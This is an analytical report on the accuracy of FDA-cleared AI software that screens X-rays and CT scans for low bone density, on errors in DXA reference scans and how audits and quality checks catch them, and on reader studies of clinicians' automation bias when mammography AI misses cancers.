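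AUC varied much less between the three sets than sensitivity did. This suggests that Rho ranked patients almost as well in the American sets, but a smaller share of those with low BMD reached its threshold. One likely reason is that the American patients had milder bone loss. Women's average density at the femoral neck was 0.66 g/cm² in Toronto, 0.71 in the OneMedNet set and 0.75 in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. People with a T-score just below −1 are the hardest to tell from people just above it.

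X-ray equipment may be another reason. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Rho detected 60% of patients with low BMD on images from GE machines but only 17% on images from Fujifilm machines, although its AUC was slightly higher on the Fujifilm images (0.90 against 0.86). If Rho overestimated everyone's bone density slightly on the Fujifilm images, it would still rank patients correctly, but most patients with low BMD would score below the threshold for an alert. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as which joints were X-rayed, so the equipment may not explain the difference.

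The choice of threshold matters at least as much. In the version that Bilbily and colleagues describe, Rho scores each patient from 1 to 10, and they report the results of treating a score of 6 or more as high risk. The American version gives only a yes-or-no result. Two of the test sets appear in both sources with nearly the same AUC, which suggests that the American version uses a stricter threshold.

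| | Score of 6 or more | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto: people with low BMD missed | 467 | about 990 |
| Toronto: false alarms | 168 | about 70 |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative: people with low BMD missed | 87 | about 150 |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative: false alarms | 60 | about 20 |

In Toronto, the stricter threshold avoids about 100 false alarms and misses about 520 more people. It can be defended because each false alarm takes up a doctor's time, and doctors may stop reading alerts that are often wrong. But it replaces false alarms, which clinicians would have noticed, with a larger number of missed cases, which they will not notice.

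### What an unflagged result means

Suppose Rho reads X-rays from 1,000 Americans, 60% of whom have low BMD, and performs as it did in the OneMedNet set, where about 61% of patients had low BMD.

| Per 1,000 people | Low BMD | Normal BMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 28 | 298 |
| Not flagged | 330 | 372 | 702 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 298 flagged people, 270 (91%) have low BMD, so a doctor who follows up Rho's alerts will nearly always find them correct. Of the 702 people without an alert, 330 also have low BMD, so the absence of an alert only lowers a patient's chance of low BMD from 60% to 47%.

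According to the FDA, 67% of American women and 40% of American men aged 50 or over have low BMD. At those rates, and with Rho's OneMedNet results for each sex, an unflagged woman has about a 53% chance of low BMD, the condition the software looks for, and an unflagged man has about a 30% chance.

These chances are for low BMD, which includes both osteopenia and osteoporosis. The FDA file gives no sensitivity for osteoporosis alone. In a separate set of 592 American patients, described below, about a third of those with low BMD at the spine had osteoporosis. If Rho missed osteoporosis as often as it misses osteopenia, roughly 100 of the 330 people it missed would have osteoporosis, or one in seven of all those it did not flag. The true figure is probably lower, since severe bone loss should be easier to detect.

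Whether a patient gets an alert also depends partly on which image Rho reads. 16 Bit tested Rho on pairs of X-rays of the same body part in the same person, taken on different days up to two years apart. The two results agreed for 86% of 269 people. For the other 14%, only one of the two X-rays would have produced an alert.

### OsteoSight and DeepXray Spina

The FDA cleared OsteoSight in September 2025 after finding it substantially equivalent to Rho (FDA, 2025). Like Rho, OsteoSight produces a report only for patients it flags. Its main test used records from 3,082 Americans, nine in ten of them women. Two-thirds had low BMD at the femoral neck, and the software flagged 37% of these patients, with a specificity of 95%.

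That sensitivity counts patients for whom the software produced no result as unflagged. Many accuracy studies leave such patients out, and among the 2,596 patients who did get a result, sensitivity was higher, at 44%. The lower figure is more useful to a doctor, who receives no alert whether the software fails to produce a result or places the patient above its threshold. By back-calculation, about 1,300 patients with low BMD got no alert. OsteoSight could not analyse the images of about 330 of them and placed the other 970 or so above its threshold. About 57% of all patients without an alert had low BMD.

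Pignolo and colleagues had reported higher sensitivity a few months earlier. In their test on 325 Americans, OsteoSight found 63% of the people with low BMD, with a specificity of 85%. Still, 78 of the 176 unflagged patients (44%) had low BMD. The AUC was 0.834, almost the same as the 0.837 in the FDA file, so the product that Naitive now sells probably ranks patients just as well but flags fewer of them. A doctor who had read only the journal article would expect the software to miss 37% of patients with low BMD, but the rate based on the FDA file is 63%.

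The two documents also seem to use different criteria for success. Pignolo and colleagues required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 0.5, as 16 Bit had done for Rho. Naitive's summary in the FDA file reports that OsteoSight met all its pre-specified criteria, although the lower end was 0.35 for the full group and 0.39 for patients with a result. The summary does not state what those criteria were.

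DeepXray Spina, from the Taiwanese company Alpha Intelligence Manifolds, analyzes X-rays of the lower spine or abdomen for signs of osteoporosis itself, with a T-score threshold of −2.5. Its June 2026 FDA file gives a sensitivity of 77% across three test sets and 68% in the American one, where about 17% of patients had osteoporosis. The software also produces no output for patients it does not flag.

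| | Condition sought | Chance before the X-ray is read | Chance if there is no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | T-score below −1, hip or spine | 60% | 47% |
| OsteoSight | T-score below −1, hip | 67% | 57% |
| DeepXray Spina | T-score of −2.5 or lower, spine | 17% | 6.5% |

No alert from DeepXray Spina is stronger evidence than no alert from the other two programs, because it cuts the chance of disease by more than half. But it applies only to the spine. A woman with a T-score of −1.5 at the spine and −2.7 at the hip has osteoporosis, yet no alert would count as a correct result for her in this test. A doctor who uses more than one of these programs would need to know which one analyzed the image, which part of the body it assessed and which threshold it used, and she can't learn any of this from a missing report.

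### Bone density from CT scans

CT is in some ways better than an ordinary X-ray for estimating bone density, because the scanner measures how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs X-rays. Software can therefore take a reading from inside a vertebra without including the overlying soft tissue. The readings still vary with the scanner model and its voltage.

The Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* describes a study in *Radiology* in which Miriam Bredella and colleagues at NYU Langone Health applied bone density software to 538,946 CT examinations of 283,499 patients. They adjusted statistically for differences between scanners and used World Health Organization data on how common osteopenia and osteoporosis are to help set a threshold for each vertebra. Three radiologists checked 1,496 randomly chosen examinations to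 see whether the software had identified the vertebrae correctly and measured in the right place, and they agreed with more than 99% of its results.

This check is impressive, but it does not show how many people with osteoporosis the software misses. A program can measure exactly the right part of a vertebra and still classify the patient wrongly. Prevalence data cannot show this either. If researchers know that a quarter of a population has osteoporosis, they can choose a threshold that flags a quarter of patients, but the flagged patients may not be the ones with the disease. To find out, they would have to compare CT and DXA results patient by patient, as the studies of X-ray software did.

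At NYU Langone, the record system adds each patient the software flags for low density to a work list, and a bone health team contacts them, arranges DXA and refers them for treatment if necessary. Bredella says this ensures that "no patient falls through the cracks". That may well be true for flagged patients, but a patient whose low density the software misses is not added to the list.

### The argument that a missed patient is no worse off

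The FDA considers the risk from false negatives low, even though Rho misses more than half of the people it looks for. The FDA reasons that Rho reads X-rays doctors ordered for other reasons, and that many of these patients would never have had a bone assessment. If Rho flags a patient, she may get an assessment she would otherwise have missed. If it does not flag her, nobody receives a report, and her doctor should go on assessing her bone health as guidelines recommend. The FDA concludes that a false negative leaves her in the same position as someone whose X-ray Rho never read.

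Bilbily and colleagues make the same argument in economic terms. They write that a false negative carries no cost because nobody would otherwise have had the information.

Both arguments hold only if doctors treat unflagged patients exactly as they would without the software. If a doctor would have ordered DXA but decides against it because Rho raised no alert, the patient is worse off than without Rho.

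The premise is most plausible for a family doctor who does not know that the hospital uses Rho, because she cannot be reassured by the absence of an alert she does not expect. It becomes less plausible once she has read several radiology reports saying that software found possible low bone density, since she may start to assume that a report without such a remark means healthy bones. It is also less plausible for the radiologist, who knows about the software from the start.

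According to the RSNA report, one in five eligible Americans undergoes osteoporosis screening. Suppose that doctors assess a random 20% of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, and that an assessment always detects low BMD.

| | Found among flagged patients | Found among unflagged patients | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | 120 |
| Rho, with doctors assessing all flagged patients and 20% of the others | 270 | 66 | 336 |
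| Rho, with doctors assessing only flagged patients | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Rho, with doctors assessing only half of the flagged patients and nobody else | 135 | 0 | 135 |

Even if doctors rely on Rho completely, they find more than twice as many people with low BMD as before, provided they follow up every alert. This is a strong argument for the software, and the FDA could have defended its decision on this ground alone, but it makes a different argument. In the third row, 66 people go undetected whom doctors would have found through their usual assessments, so some missed patients are worse off than they would have been without the software.

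The overall gain also depends on how well doctors did without the software. If they had already assessed half of all patients, they would have found 300 people with low BMD, and complete reliance on Rho would reduce this to 270. If they had assessed 20% before using Rho and then followed up only half of its alerts, complete reliance would bring hardly any gain. Complete reliance is an extreme assumption, but partial reliance would change the results in the same direction.

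Hospitals could also undermine the FDA's premise, even if no individual doctor changed her habits. Bredella and Georg Feuerriegel, a radiologist who co-wrote an editorial on her study, both think CT-based screening could reduce the number of DXA scans. Feuerriegel told RSNA that it "could substantially reduce the need for dedicated screening examinations". If hospitals cut back on DXA for that reason, unflagged patients would no longer receive the care the FDA's argument assumes.

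### How the rules deal with missed patients

The FDA (2024) order that approved Rho also created a new class of device, and its rules apply to later devices in the class, such as OsteoSight and DeepXray Spina. The order lists four risks and the measures against each.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| Wrong care because clinicians misinterpret the output or rely on it too much | Performance testing, labelling, monitoring after sale |
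| False positives | Performance testing, labelling, monitoring after sale |
| False negatives | Labelling |
| Software failure that delays or prevents results | Software testing and hazard analysis |

False negatives are the only one of these risks that the FDA addresses with labelling alone, because it considers a missed patient no worse off. But the FDA also lists overreliance, so it did consider that clinicians might trust the software too much. If they do, a false negative can change a patient's care, and the two risks are no longer separate. Performance testing did measure how often Rho misses people, but in its order the FDA does not count such testing as protection against misses.

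Rho's labelling states that doctors should not use the software to rule out low BMD, and that the absence of a report "should not be considered as a negative finding". The manufacturer must also give the results for every demographic subgroup. But a family doctor who never handles the software has little reason to read its labelling.

The FDA also responded to the low sensitivity in the American sets by requiring Rho's report to state that a negative result does not necessarily mean normal density. Rho produces reports only for patients it flags, so doctors see this warning only with positive results. A radiologist who sees it often may still remember it when she reads an X-ray without an alert.

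Once Rho is on sale, 16 Bit must monitor its performance. The company automatically tracks the percentage of X-rays that Rho flags at each site and across sites. If the percentage drifts, 16 Bit must look for the cause. If the drift is significant, it must also inform customers and may change the warnings or the approved uses. Tracking the percentage could reveal a sudden failure, for instance after a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, but a changing mix of patients can hide or mimic a fall in sensitivity. 16 Bit also plans to collect data from clinicians, hospitals and patient registries. The plan, as the FDA summarises it, does not include DXA scans of unflagged patients, which would measure the misses directly.

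Some bone density software falls outside these rules. The FDA (2025) cleared BunkerHill BMD as a bone densitometer, the existing category for machines that measure bone density, rather than in Rho's class.

Later public records give no sign that Rho's labelling or performance has changed. The 2025 file on OsteoSight repeats Rho's original instructions, including the warning against using it to rule out low BMD. The 2026 file on DeepXray Spina still describes Rho's output as a yes-or-no result at a T-score of −1. Rho's entry in the American device database, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, lists it as on sale but contains no accuracy figures.

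### What accuracy studies leave untested

The accuracy studies of Rho, OsteoSight and DeepXray Spina all used stored images and DXA results. No doctor saw the software's output while treating these patients, so the studies cannot show whether doctors relied on it. Radiologists are free to leave an alert out of their reports, and the studies also cannot show how often they pass one on or how often the patient then gets DXA.

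Most of the people in these tests had DXA because a doctor had already thought it worthwhile, although the Osteoarthritis Initiative scanned its participants for research. The software is meant mainly for people whom nobody has thought to scan. If their bone loss is milder, sensitivity could be lower in practice than in the tests, just as Rho's sensitivity was lower in the American sets than in Toronto. Low BMD might also be less common among them, in which case fewer of the people the software doesn't flag would have it.

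Naitive did not carry out a prospective study of OsteoSight for the FDA. Such a study would have followed patients from the time the software read their X-rays. Pignolo and colleagues call for studies of this kind that include fractures and quality of life among their outcomes. Feuerriegel also wants research into which combinations of CT screening and follow-up, if any, improve patients' health.

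A hospital could test the FDA's premise without waiting for fractures, by measuring how often doctors order DXA for patients aged 50 or over who have an ordinary X-ray. It would need to compare patients the software does not flag with similar patients from before doctors used it, since unflagged patients are on average healthier and should need slightly fewer scans. The simplest way is to run the software for the first few months without telling doctors, and store its results. The hospital could then compare DXA orders for unflagged patients before and after doctors learned about the software. If doctors ordered DXA less often for these patients afterwards, they would be treating the missing alert as reassurance.

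## Audits of bone scans: how the reference test misses disease

The accuracy studies of Rho, OsteoSight and DeepXray Spina counted a patient as healthy if DXA put her bone density above the threshold. But DXA can be wrong. If arthritis has pushed a woman's spine reading above the threshold, the study records a correct negative when the software does not flag her X-ray and a false alarm when it does. In ordinary care, a falsely high scan can do more harm than a missing software alert, because most doctors will treat the DXA result as final and order no further test.

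The International Society for Clinical Densitometry (ISCD) is a professional body for people who perform and interpret bone scans. Its patient guide, *How to know if you've had a good quality DXA scan* (2025), describes DXA as very accurate when the technologist performs it correctly and the patient's anatomy is normal. Older patients often don't have normal anatomy. *Best Practices for Dual-Energy X-ray Absorptiometry Measurement and Reporting* (Lewiecki, Binkley and colleagues, 2016) lists worn spinal joints and calcium in the aorta among the common consequences of ageing that can distort a scan.

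### How a scan comes out too high

DXA produces a flat image and cannot determine depth, as Banks, Farrell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving DXA quality by avoiding common technical and diagnostic pitfalls*. The scanner adds up all the mineral in the path of the beam and divides the total by the area of the bone's outline. The result is too high if something other than the bone contributes mineral, or if the outline has shrunk while the mineral has not.

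An arthritic spine grows bony spurs called osteophytes, which show up on the scan as extra density even though the inside of the vertebra is as thin as before. They raise measured spine density by roughly 9.5% to 13.9%. They are also common. *Common errors in dual-energy x-ray absorptiometry (DXA) examinations* (Rosendo, Silva and Gondim, 2025) reports them in 64 of 100 Brazilian scans.

A collapsed vertebra can make the spine look denser on a scan, because the same amount of mineral is divided by a smaller area. Suppose each of the four vertebrae in a spine scan, L1 to L4, holds 11.25 g of mineral over 15 cm², a density of 0.75 g/cm². If L3 fractures because the bone is weak and loses a fifth of its height, its area falls to 12 cm² while its mineral stays the same, so its density rises to 0.94 g/cm². The four vertebrae together now hold 45 g over 57 cm², or 0.79 g/cm², so the fracture has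 raised the measured density of the spine by 5%.

The aorta runs in front of the spine, so calcium in its wall also lies in the beam. In *Validity of the DEXA diagnosis of involutional osteoporosis*, Humadi, Alhadithi and Alkudiari (2010) consider that this calcium matters little and that the most severe error occurs when the software analyses metal or another dense object as bone. Coins, zips and clips can raise the reading. Banks and colleagues also tell patients to take no calcium tablets in the 24 hours before a scan.

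Technologists may measure the wrong piece of bone. They usually identify the vertebrae by counting up from the top of the pelvis, which is level with the gap between L4 and L5, but some people have four or six lumbar vertebrae instead of five. If they label L2 as L1, the density reading will be too high. At the hip, the femoral neck becomes less dense away from the ball of the joint, so placing the measuring box too close to the ball also gives a high reading.

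The position of the leg also affects a hip scan. *Updated practice guideline for dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA)* (Slart, Punda and colleagues, 2024) recommends turning the leg inwards by 15° to 20° so that the femoral neck lies parallel to the table. Otherwise, the neck points partly towards the detector and looks shorter, so the same mineral covers a smaller area. Rosendo and colleagues found poor rotation in 45% of their scans. However, turning the leg outwards raises the measured density of the femoral neck by only about 0.005 g/cm² on average, which is less than a twentieth of a T-score unit if the standard deviation is 0.12 g/cm². Auditors can easily see this fault, but it will seldom change a diagnosis.

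A scanner's readings may drift over months as the X-ray tube and detector wear out, or shift suddenly, for instance after someone moves the machine to another room. The error can make readings too high or too low, and it affects every patient scanned until somebody notices.

The T-score can be wrong even when the density is correct, because it depends on the reference group of young adults with whom the patient is compared. A reference group with a lower average density gives the patient a higher T-score. For the hip, several professional societies recommend using American white women aged 20 to 29 as the reference group for everyone. For the spine, each manufacturer has its own reference data, so the same patient may get different T-scores on two makes of scanner.

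The doctor who interprets the scan can also turn correct T-scores into a wrong diagnosis. ISCD's *US Adult DXA Sample Report 2025* (2025) tells doctors who have scans of both hips to use the lowest score rather than the mean. A woman with T-scores of −2.6 on the left and −2.2 on the right has osteoporosis by this rule. If the doctor averages the two scores, the result is −2.4 and the woman is diagnosed with osteopenia.

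### A 6% error near the threshold

Suppose the software uses a young adult average of 1.047 g/cm² for the spine and a standard deviation of 0.11. A woman with a true spine density of 0.750 g/cm² has a T-score of (0.750 − 1.047) ÷ 0.11 = −2.7, which indicates osteoporosis. If the scan reads 6% too high, her density appears as 0.795 and her T-score as −2.3, so she is reported as having osteopenia. The table also shows results for the low and high ends of the range for osteophytes.

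| Error | Measured density (g/cm²) | T-score | Diagnosis from the spine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | −2.7 | Osteoporosis |
| 6% too high | 0.795 | −2.3 | Osteopenia |
| 9.5% too high | 0.821 | −2.1 | Osteopenia |
| 13.9% too high | 0.854 | −1.8 | Osteopenia |

An error of just under 4% would have been enough, since it raises the score to −2.4 when rounded to one decimal place. If osteophytes add 9.5%, a woman's spine scan would show osteoporosis only if her true score were about −3.1 or lower.

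Diagnosis uses the lowest valid T-score, so a falsely high spine score leads to a false negative only if the hip score is also above −2.5. But some women have osteoporosis only in the spine, and the hip score can't correct the error for them. The same rule makes falsely low scores more damaging, because one is enough for a diagnosis of osteoporosis even if the other sites look healthy.

### Errors that make bone look too weak

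If the technologist labels the lowest rib-bearing vertebra, T12, as L1, the spine's measured density comes out too low. It also comes out too low when the spine is twisted, by about 20% at 60° of rotation and by about 10% in marked scoliosis. A man's T-score is lower when he is compared with young men instead of young women, because young men's bones are denser.

In *Incorrect Spine Analysis*, Morgan describes a 32-year-old woman who had been diagnosed with osteoporosis in an earlier report and had received at least four doses of denosumab, a drug that slows bone loss. Her new doctor was unwilling to order more and sent her to a specialist clinic. There, Morgan saw that the technologist had marked two vertebrae together as L3 and the sacrum, part of the pelvis, as L4. The area marked as L4 had a score of −3.8 compared with women her age. A repeat scan showed normal density for her age, and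 the clinic did not give her denosumab.

*Quality assessment in bone densitometry* reports another case, in which the T-score of a patient's left hip fell from −1.7 to −2.7 in six months. Staff reanalysed the scan with the measuring region correctly placed and got −2.0 on the left and −1.5 on the right, both in the range for osteopenia.

In both cases, somebody looked at the image again because the number was alarming. A falsely high reading is much less likely to lead to a second look. It might show that a 70-year-old woman's bones are a little thin, which is the result most women her age get.

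### What auditors found

Of 2,476 patients who came to one hospital for a new DXA, 485 had previously been scanned elsewhere, at 37 centres in all. A radiologist reviewed these earlier scans and found at least one error in 451 of them (93%), and 558 errors altogether. Of these errors, 441 (79%) were in data analysis, such as including a vertebra that should have been left out. Another 66 were in the patient's position, 39 were artefacts such as metal, and 12 were wrong personal details. These counts do not show how many patients would have received a different diagnosis, or whether the mistakes made bone look stronger or weaker.

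In an American audit, three certified technologists and three doctors reviewed the scans of 345 patients referred to osteoporosis clinics to find errors and judge whether they mattered. The technologists found technical errors in 90% of patients, but these affected the interpretation in only 13%. The doctors also found errors of interpretation in 80% of patients. According to *DXA Measurement Specs*, an American College of Radiology document, 42% of these errors were likely to affect patients' care. Of these serious errors, 70% were wrong information about whether density had changed since an earlier scan. Another 22% were wrong diagnoses, which works out at roughly 25 to 30 of the 345 patients. That figure includes both missed disease and overdiagnosis, so fewer patients than that were falsely reassured.

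The Brazilian study by Rosendo and colleagues addresses the direction of the errors, though not very convincingly. An endocrinologist with more than ten years' experience reanalysed 100 scans performed by local radiology clinics and found at least one fault in 76. In the original reports, 34% of patients had osteoporosis, 44% osteopenia and 22% normal density. Among the scans with faults, normal results were more common and osteoporosis less common, which Rosendo and colleagues take as a sign of false negatives.

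Another possible explanation is that people with osteophytes, which were the reason most of the faulty scans were in that group, may differ from other patients in their true bone density. To separate the two explanations, the endocrinologist would have had to correct each scan and compare the new diagnosis with the old one, but the study gives no corrected diagnoses. The numbers are also somewhat unreliable, since the paper gives the rate of wrong measuring regions as 35% in its results and 20% in its discussion.

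Scans from Ecuador do not show the Brazilian pattern. A radiologist there judged 57 of 141 scans unfit for measuring bone density, but the results of these 57 patients were similar to those of the whole group. Ten (18%) had a normal result, against 16% overall, and 24 (42%) had osteoporosis, against 38% overall.

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who corrected common errors in a set of scans and recalculated the results. Average density fell from 0.811 to 0.781 g/cm², and the average T-score from −2.14 to −2.20. The original scans had overestimated density slightly on average, but correcting them did not significantly change the diagnoses. Errors in individual patients may have been much larger than the average, so there could still have been some false negatives. But the result makes it unlikely that when an audit finds faults in 90% of scans, nearly as many diagnoses are wrong.

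The high error rates may also reflect how the auditors found their patients. People often reach an osteoporosis clinic because a result puzzled someone, as in Morgan's case, so clinics see a disproportionate number of bad scans. The hospital that reviewed 485 earlier scans took consecutive patients, which reduces this bias, but these patients had all changed centres, some perhaps because they were unhappy with the first one. Error rates also vary widely between centres. Rosendo and colleagues cite rates of mislabelled vertebrae ranging from 10.5% to 65.5% at Turkish institutions.

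A woman with a falsely normal scan has no reason to visit an osteoporosis clinic, so an audit of referrals is likely to leave her out. Such audits could therefore understate how often errors falsely reassure patients, even if they overstate how often scans contain errors.

All these audits compare one reading of a scan with another, but Humadi and colleagues compared DXA with bone samples. They took small samples from the femoral neck of 75 patients during surgery for a broken hip, and scanned the other hip five to ten days later. The samples showed osteoporosis under the microscope in 51 patients. DXA gave 45 of them a T-score of −2.5 or lower and missed the other six, a sensitivity of 88%. Those six made up 29% of the 21 patients whose T-score was above −2.5.

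These six patients are weak evidence of faulty scans. Humadi and colleagues diagnosed osteoporosis from the amount of newly formed, unmineralised bone and the number of surfaces covered by bone-building cells. These features show how actively bone is renewing itself, whereas DXA measures how much mineral it contains. A patient could have slow renewal and a normal amount of mineral, in which case the two results would differ but both be correct. The samples also came from the broken hip, while the scans were of the other hip.

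### Why the referring doctor cannot see the error

In a survey of ISCD members, 71% of clinicians and 45% of technologists said they saw an incorrect interpretation of a DXA scan at least once a month, and 98% of clinicians thought poor reports harmed patients. Only 21% of the clinicians (743 of 3,488) and 32% of the technologists (754 of 2,362) replied, and those annoyed by bad reports may have been more likely to answer. The percentages who saw errors monthly are also not error rates, since a specialist may read hundreds of scans a month. The survey does show that experts can recognise many incorrect interpretations.

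An ISCD member usually recognises an error because she has the image and knows how to read it, but a family doctor often has only the printed result. Yet referring clinicians rely on these reports when they decide on further tests, drugs and referrals, as *DXA Quality Matters* (Lewiecki, Binkley and Petak) points out.

In the earlier example, the doctor receives a spine T-score of −2.3, the same score she would receive for a woman with a true density of 0.795 g/cm². She cannot see the bony spurs, or the collapsed vertebra that is denser than its neighbours. If the hip score is −2.2, its agreement with the spine score makes the wrong result more believable.

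Larger errors are easier to notice. Slart and colleagues suggest considering a forearm scan when the spine and hip differ by more than one T-score unit. But an error of 4% to 6% can move a patient across the threshold while changing the T-score by less than half a unit, so clinicians will not notice it.

On some scanners, the software automatically places the measuring box on the hip, and the technologist should move it if it is in the wrong place. Unlike the family doctor, the technologist and the interpreting doctor have the image and could catch a misplaced box. A technologist who leaves a visibly misplaced box alone because the software put it there is showing automation bias. An interpreting doctor who signs the report without looking at the image repeats the mistake.

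### Checks on the scanner

Clinics use a phantom, an object of known density, to check whether a scanner's readings have changed. A spine phantom looks roughly like a short piece of spine and is made of aluminium or hydroxyapatite, the mineral found in bone. Slart and colleagues recommend scanning it every day before the first patient, or at least three times a week. Lewiecki and colleagues set a minimum of once a week.

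Staff scan the phantom ten times and take the average as the baseline. They then plot each new reading on a chart with limits 1.5% above and below that baseline. If a reading falls outside the limits, they scan the phantom again, and if the second reading is also outside, they stop scanning patients until an engineer has serviced the machine. They should also look at the whole chart from time to time, because a slow drift can show up as a slope long before any reading crosses a limit.

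This works well for the fault it is meant to catch. An error of 1.5% changes the T-score in the earlier example by only 0.1, while a scanner that had drifted by 6% would fall far outside the limits. But the limits are set around the scanner's own baseline, so if the scanner already read 6% too high when staff set the baseline, the chart would still look stable. Staff would notice the error only if they compared the baseline with the phantom's known density.

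A phantom cannot reveal most of the faults described above because they do not come from the scanner. A phantom has no arthritis, collapsed vertebra or sixth lumbar vertebra, and coins are not scanned with it. Technologists position it the same way every time, and its measured density is not compared with that of healthy young women. A clinic can therefore have a flawless phantom record and still mislabel vertebrae, misplace the hip box, fail to rotate the leg, count osteophytes as bone or use the wrong reference population.

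When a clinic replaces its scanner, it also needs to check that the old and new machines agree, which is called cross-calibration. If the new scanner is the same model, staff scan a phantom ten times on each machine, and Slart and colleagues want the averages to agree within 1%, preferably 0.5%. If the make or technology differs, staff have to scan patients on both machines, because manufacturers use different methods to detect the edges of bone and define measuring regions.

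Without this step, a new scanner can hide bone loss. Suppose a woman's density falls by 4%, from 0.750 to 0.720 g/cm², while the clinic switches to a machine that reads 4% higher. Her next result is 0.749, and her doctor concludes that her bones are stable.

Even on one well-kept scanner, two scans of the same person differ slightly, mainly because she never lies in exactly the same position twice. To find out by how much, a technologist scans 30 patients twice, or 15 patients three times, and has them get off the table in between. The typical spread of the repeated results (their root mean square standard deviation) is the precision error. From this the clinic calculates the smallest difference that it can treat as a real change with 95% confidence:

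Least significant change = 2.77 × precision error

The factor 2.77 is 1.96 × √2. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the √2 accounts for random error in both scans. With a precision error of 0.010 g/cm², the least significant change is 0.028 g/cm². If a woman's density falls from 0.790 to 0.770 g/cm², the report should describe it as stable, although she may well have lost bone.

The least significant change should not exceed 5.3% for the spine, 5.0% for the total hip and 6.9% for the femoral neck. In the woman from the earlier example, a clinic at the spine limit could not confirm a loss smaller than about 0.04 g/cm², which is more than a third of a T-score unit.

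This calculation prevents doctors from mistaking random variation for real change, which matters because wrong statements about change were the most common serious error in the American audit. It doesn't correct errors present in both scans. If osteophytes add 10% each time, the two results will agree closely but both will be too high. If the osteophytes grow between scans, they can make a patient who is losing bone appear to gain it.

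### Checks on the image and the report

Someone has to look at the image to find faults that come from the patient or the technologist. Slart and colleagues recommend checking position, artefacts, measuring regions, the bone edges drawn by the software, and personal details, in that order. This visual check is the only one described here that can reveal osteophytes, collapsed vertebrae or wrong labels.

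Under a rule from Lewiecki and colleagues, an interpreter may exclude a vertebra if it is clearly abnormal and its T-score differs from those of its neighbours by more than 1.0, provided that at least two vertebrae remain. In the example of the collapsed L3, if all four vertebrae have the same reference values, L3 has a T-score of −1.0 and the others −2.7. Excluding L3 changes the spine score from −2.3 back to −2.7. The interpreter should also report the collapse, which may justify the diagnosis on its own.

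The rule is less useful when arthritis affects the whole lower spine, because every vertebra is too dense and none stands out. If fewer than two usable vertebrae remain, the interpreter has to rely on the hip or add a forearm scan.

The quality of image review depends on the reviewer. Lewiecki and colleagues note that American state and local rules typically require no specific qualification for interpreting DXA. Poor practice also occurs outside the United States. DOTmed reports that many centres fell short of quality standards in an international survey of fracture clinics, which received usable replies from 121 of the 331 asked.

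Reporting templates are meant to make the interpreter at least consider the main sources of error. The ISCD sample report has fields for the make and model of the scanner, the vertebrae measured, technical limitations at each site, the clinic's least significant change and a single diagnosis based on the lowest T-score. It also has a standard sentence for when the earlier scan came from a machine that the clinic has not cross-calibrated. By contrast, a report shown in Morgan's *DXA Report Problems* gave a range of T-scores, diagnosed "borderline osteoporosis", which is not a recognised category, and listed changes in density without indicating whether they exceeded random error.

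The American auditors tested a template at two of the sites their patients had come from. Before its introduction, 37% of 298 patients had a report with a major error, compared with 17% of 200 afterwards (odds ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The improvement is large for an inexpensive measure. But the comparison had no control group, so other changes at the two sites, including the attention that an audit attracts, may have contributed.

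A template probably helps most with errors in the report itself, such as two diagnoses for one patient or a meaningless change in density. It helps with osteophytes only if the interpreter looks for them. The ISCD version asks for a comment on technical limitations "if appropriate", so a family doctor who finds no comment cannot tell whether the specialist saw a clean image or never opened it. If the template required an entry, such as "images reviewed, no vertebra excluded", the specialist would at least have to state that she had looked.

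## Reader experiments: what clinicians do when the machine misses

A specialist who opens the image behind a scan report can often find errors in the report if she looks as carefully as she would have without the machine's result. Researchers test whether clinicians do this in reader studies, where clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, usually once with the machine and once without. The researchers already know who has the disease, so they can count the missed cases that nobody notices in ordinary care. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether a woman had cancer.

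### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, gave 60 mammograms to ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers assessed the cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious regions and gives each a score of up to 100. An eye tracker recorded their gaze. Of the 60 women, 40 had cancer. The AI marked 26 of these cancers and missed the other 14, and it falsely flagged 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

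The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall (p = 0.002). These figures come from *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full paper in the journal *Radiology*.

On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader wanted to recall 11 of these healthy women for further tests when reading alone and eight or nine with the AI. In one case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had marked three regions of that mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

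This is the opposite of what automation bias predicts, since a reader who follows the AI should recall more healthy women when it marks something. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, concludes that experienced readers judged the false alarms well but succumbed to automation bias when the AI missed a cancer (reported in Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A less flattering explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round whatever the AI did. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the cases a second time. Having half the readers start with the AI would have solved this.

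Recalls fell by 18 percentage points among the healthy women with false alarms and by 32 points among the women with missed cancers. If a general reluctance to recall lowered both rates by 18 points, the missing marks would explain only about 14 points of the drop among the women with missed cancers. But the AI may also have caused that reluctance, because a reader who sees a region marked with a score of 10 out of 100 may conclude that it is probably harmless. In that case, the whole 32-point drop could be due to the AI.

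### Did the readers stop looking?

The eye tracker counted fixations, which are pauses of the gaze on one area. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it, or about 14 and 13 fixations in a 30-second reading.

The sources disagree about where a second change occurred, a fall in average fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract and Hall's article both report it for the false alarms, while AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. The first version is more likely, because Hall also quotes Taib and colleagues describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false alarms. Even if both changes occurred on the missed cancers, the time readers spent on fixations would have fallen by only about a tenth.

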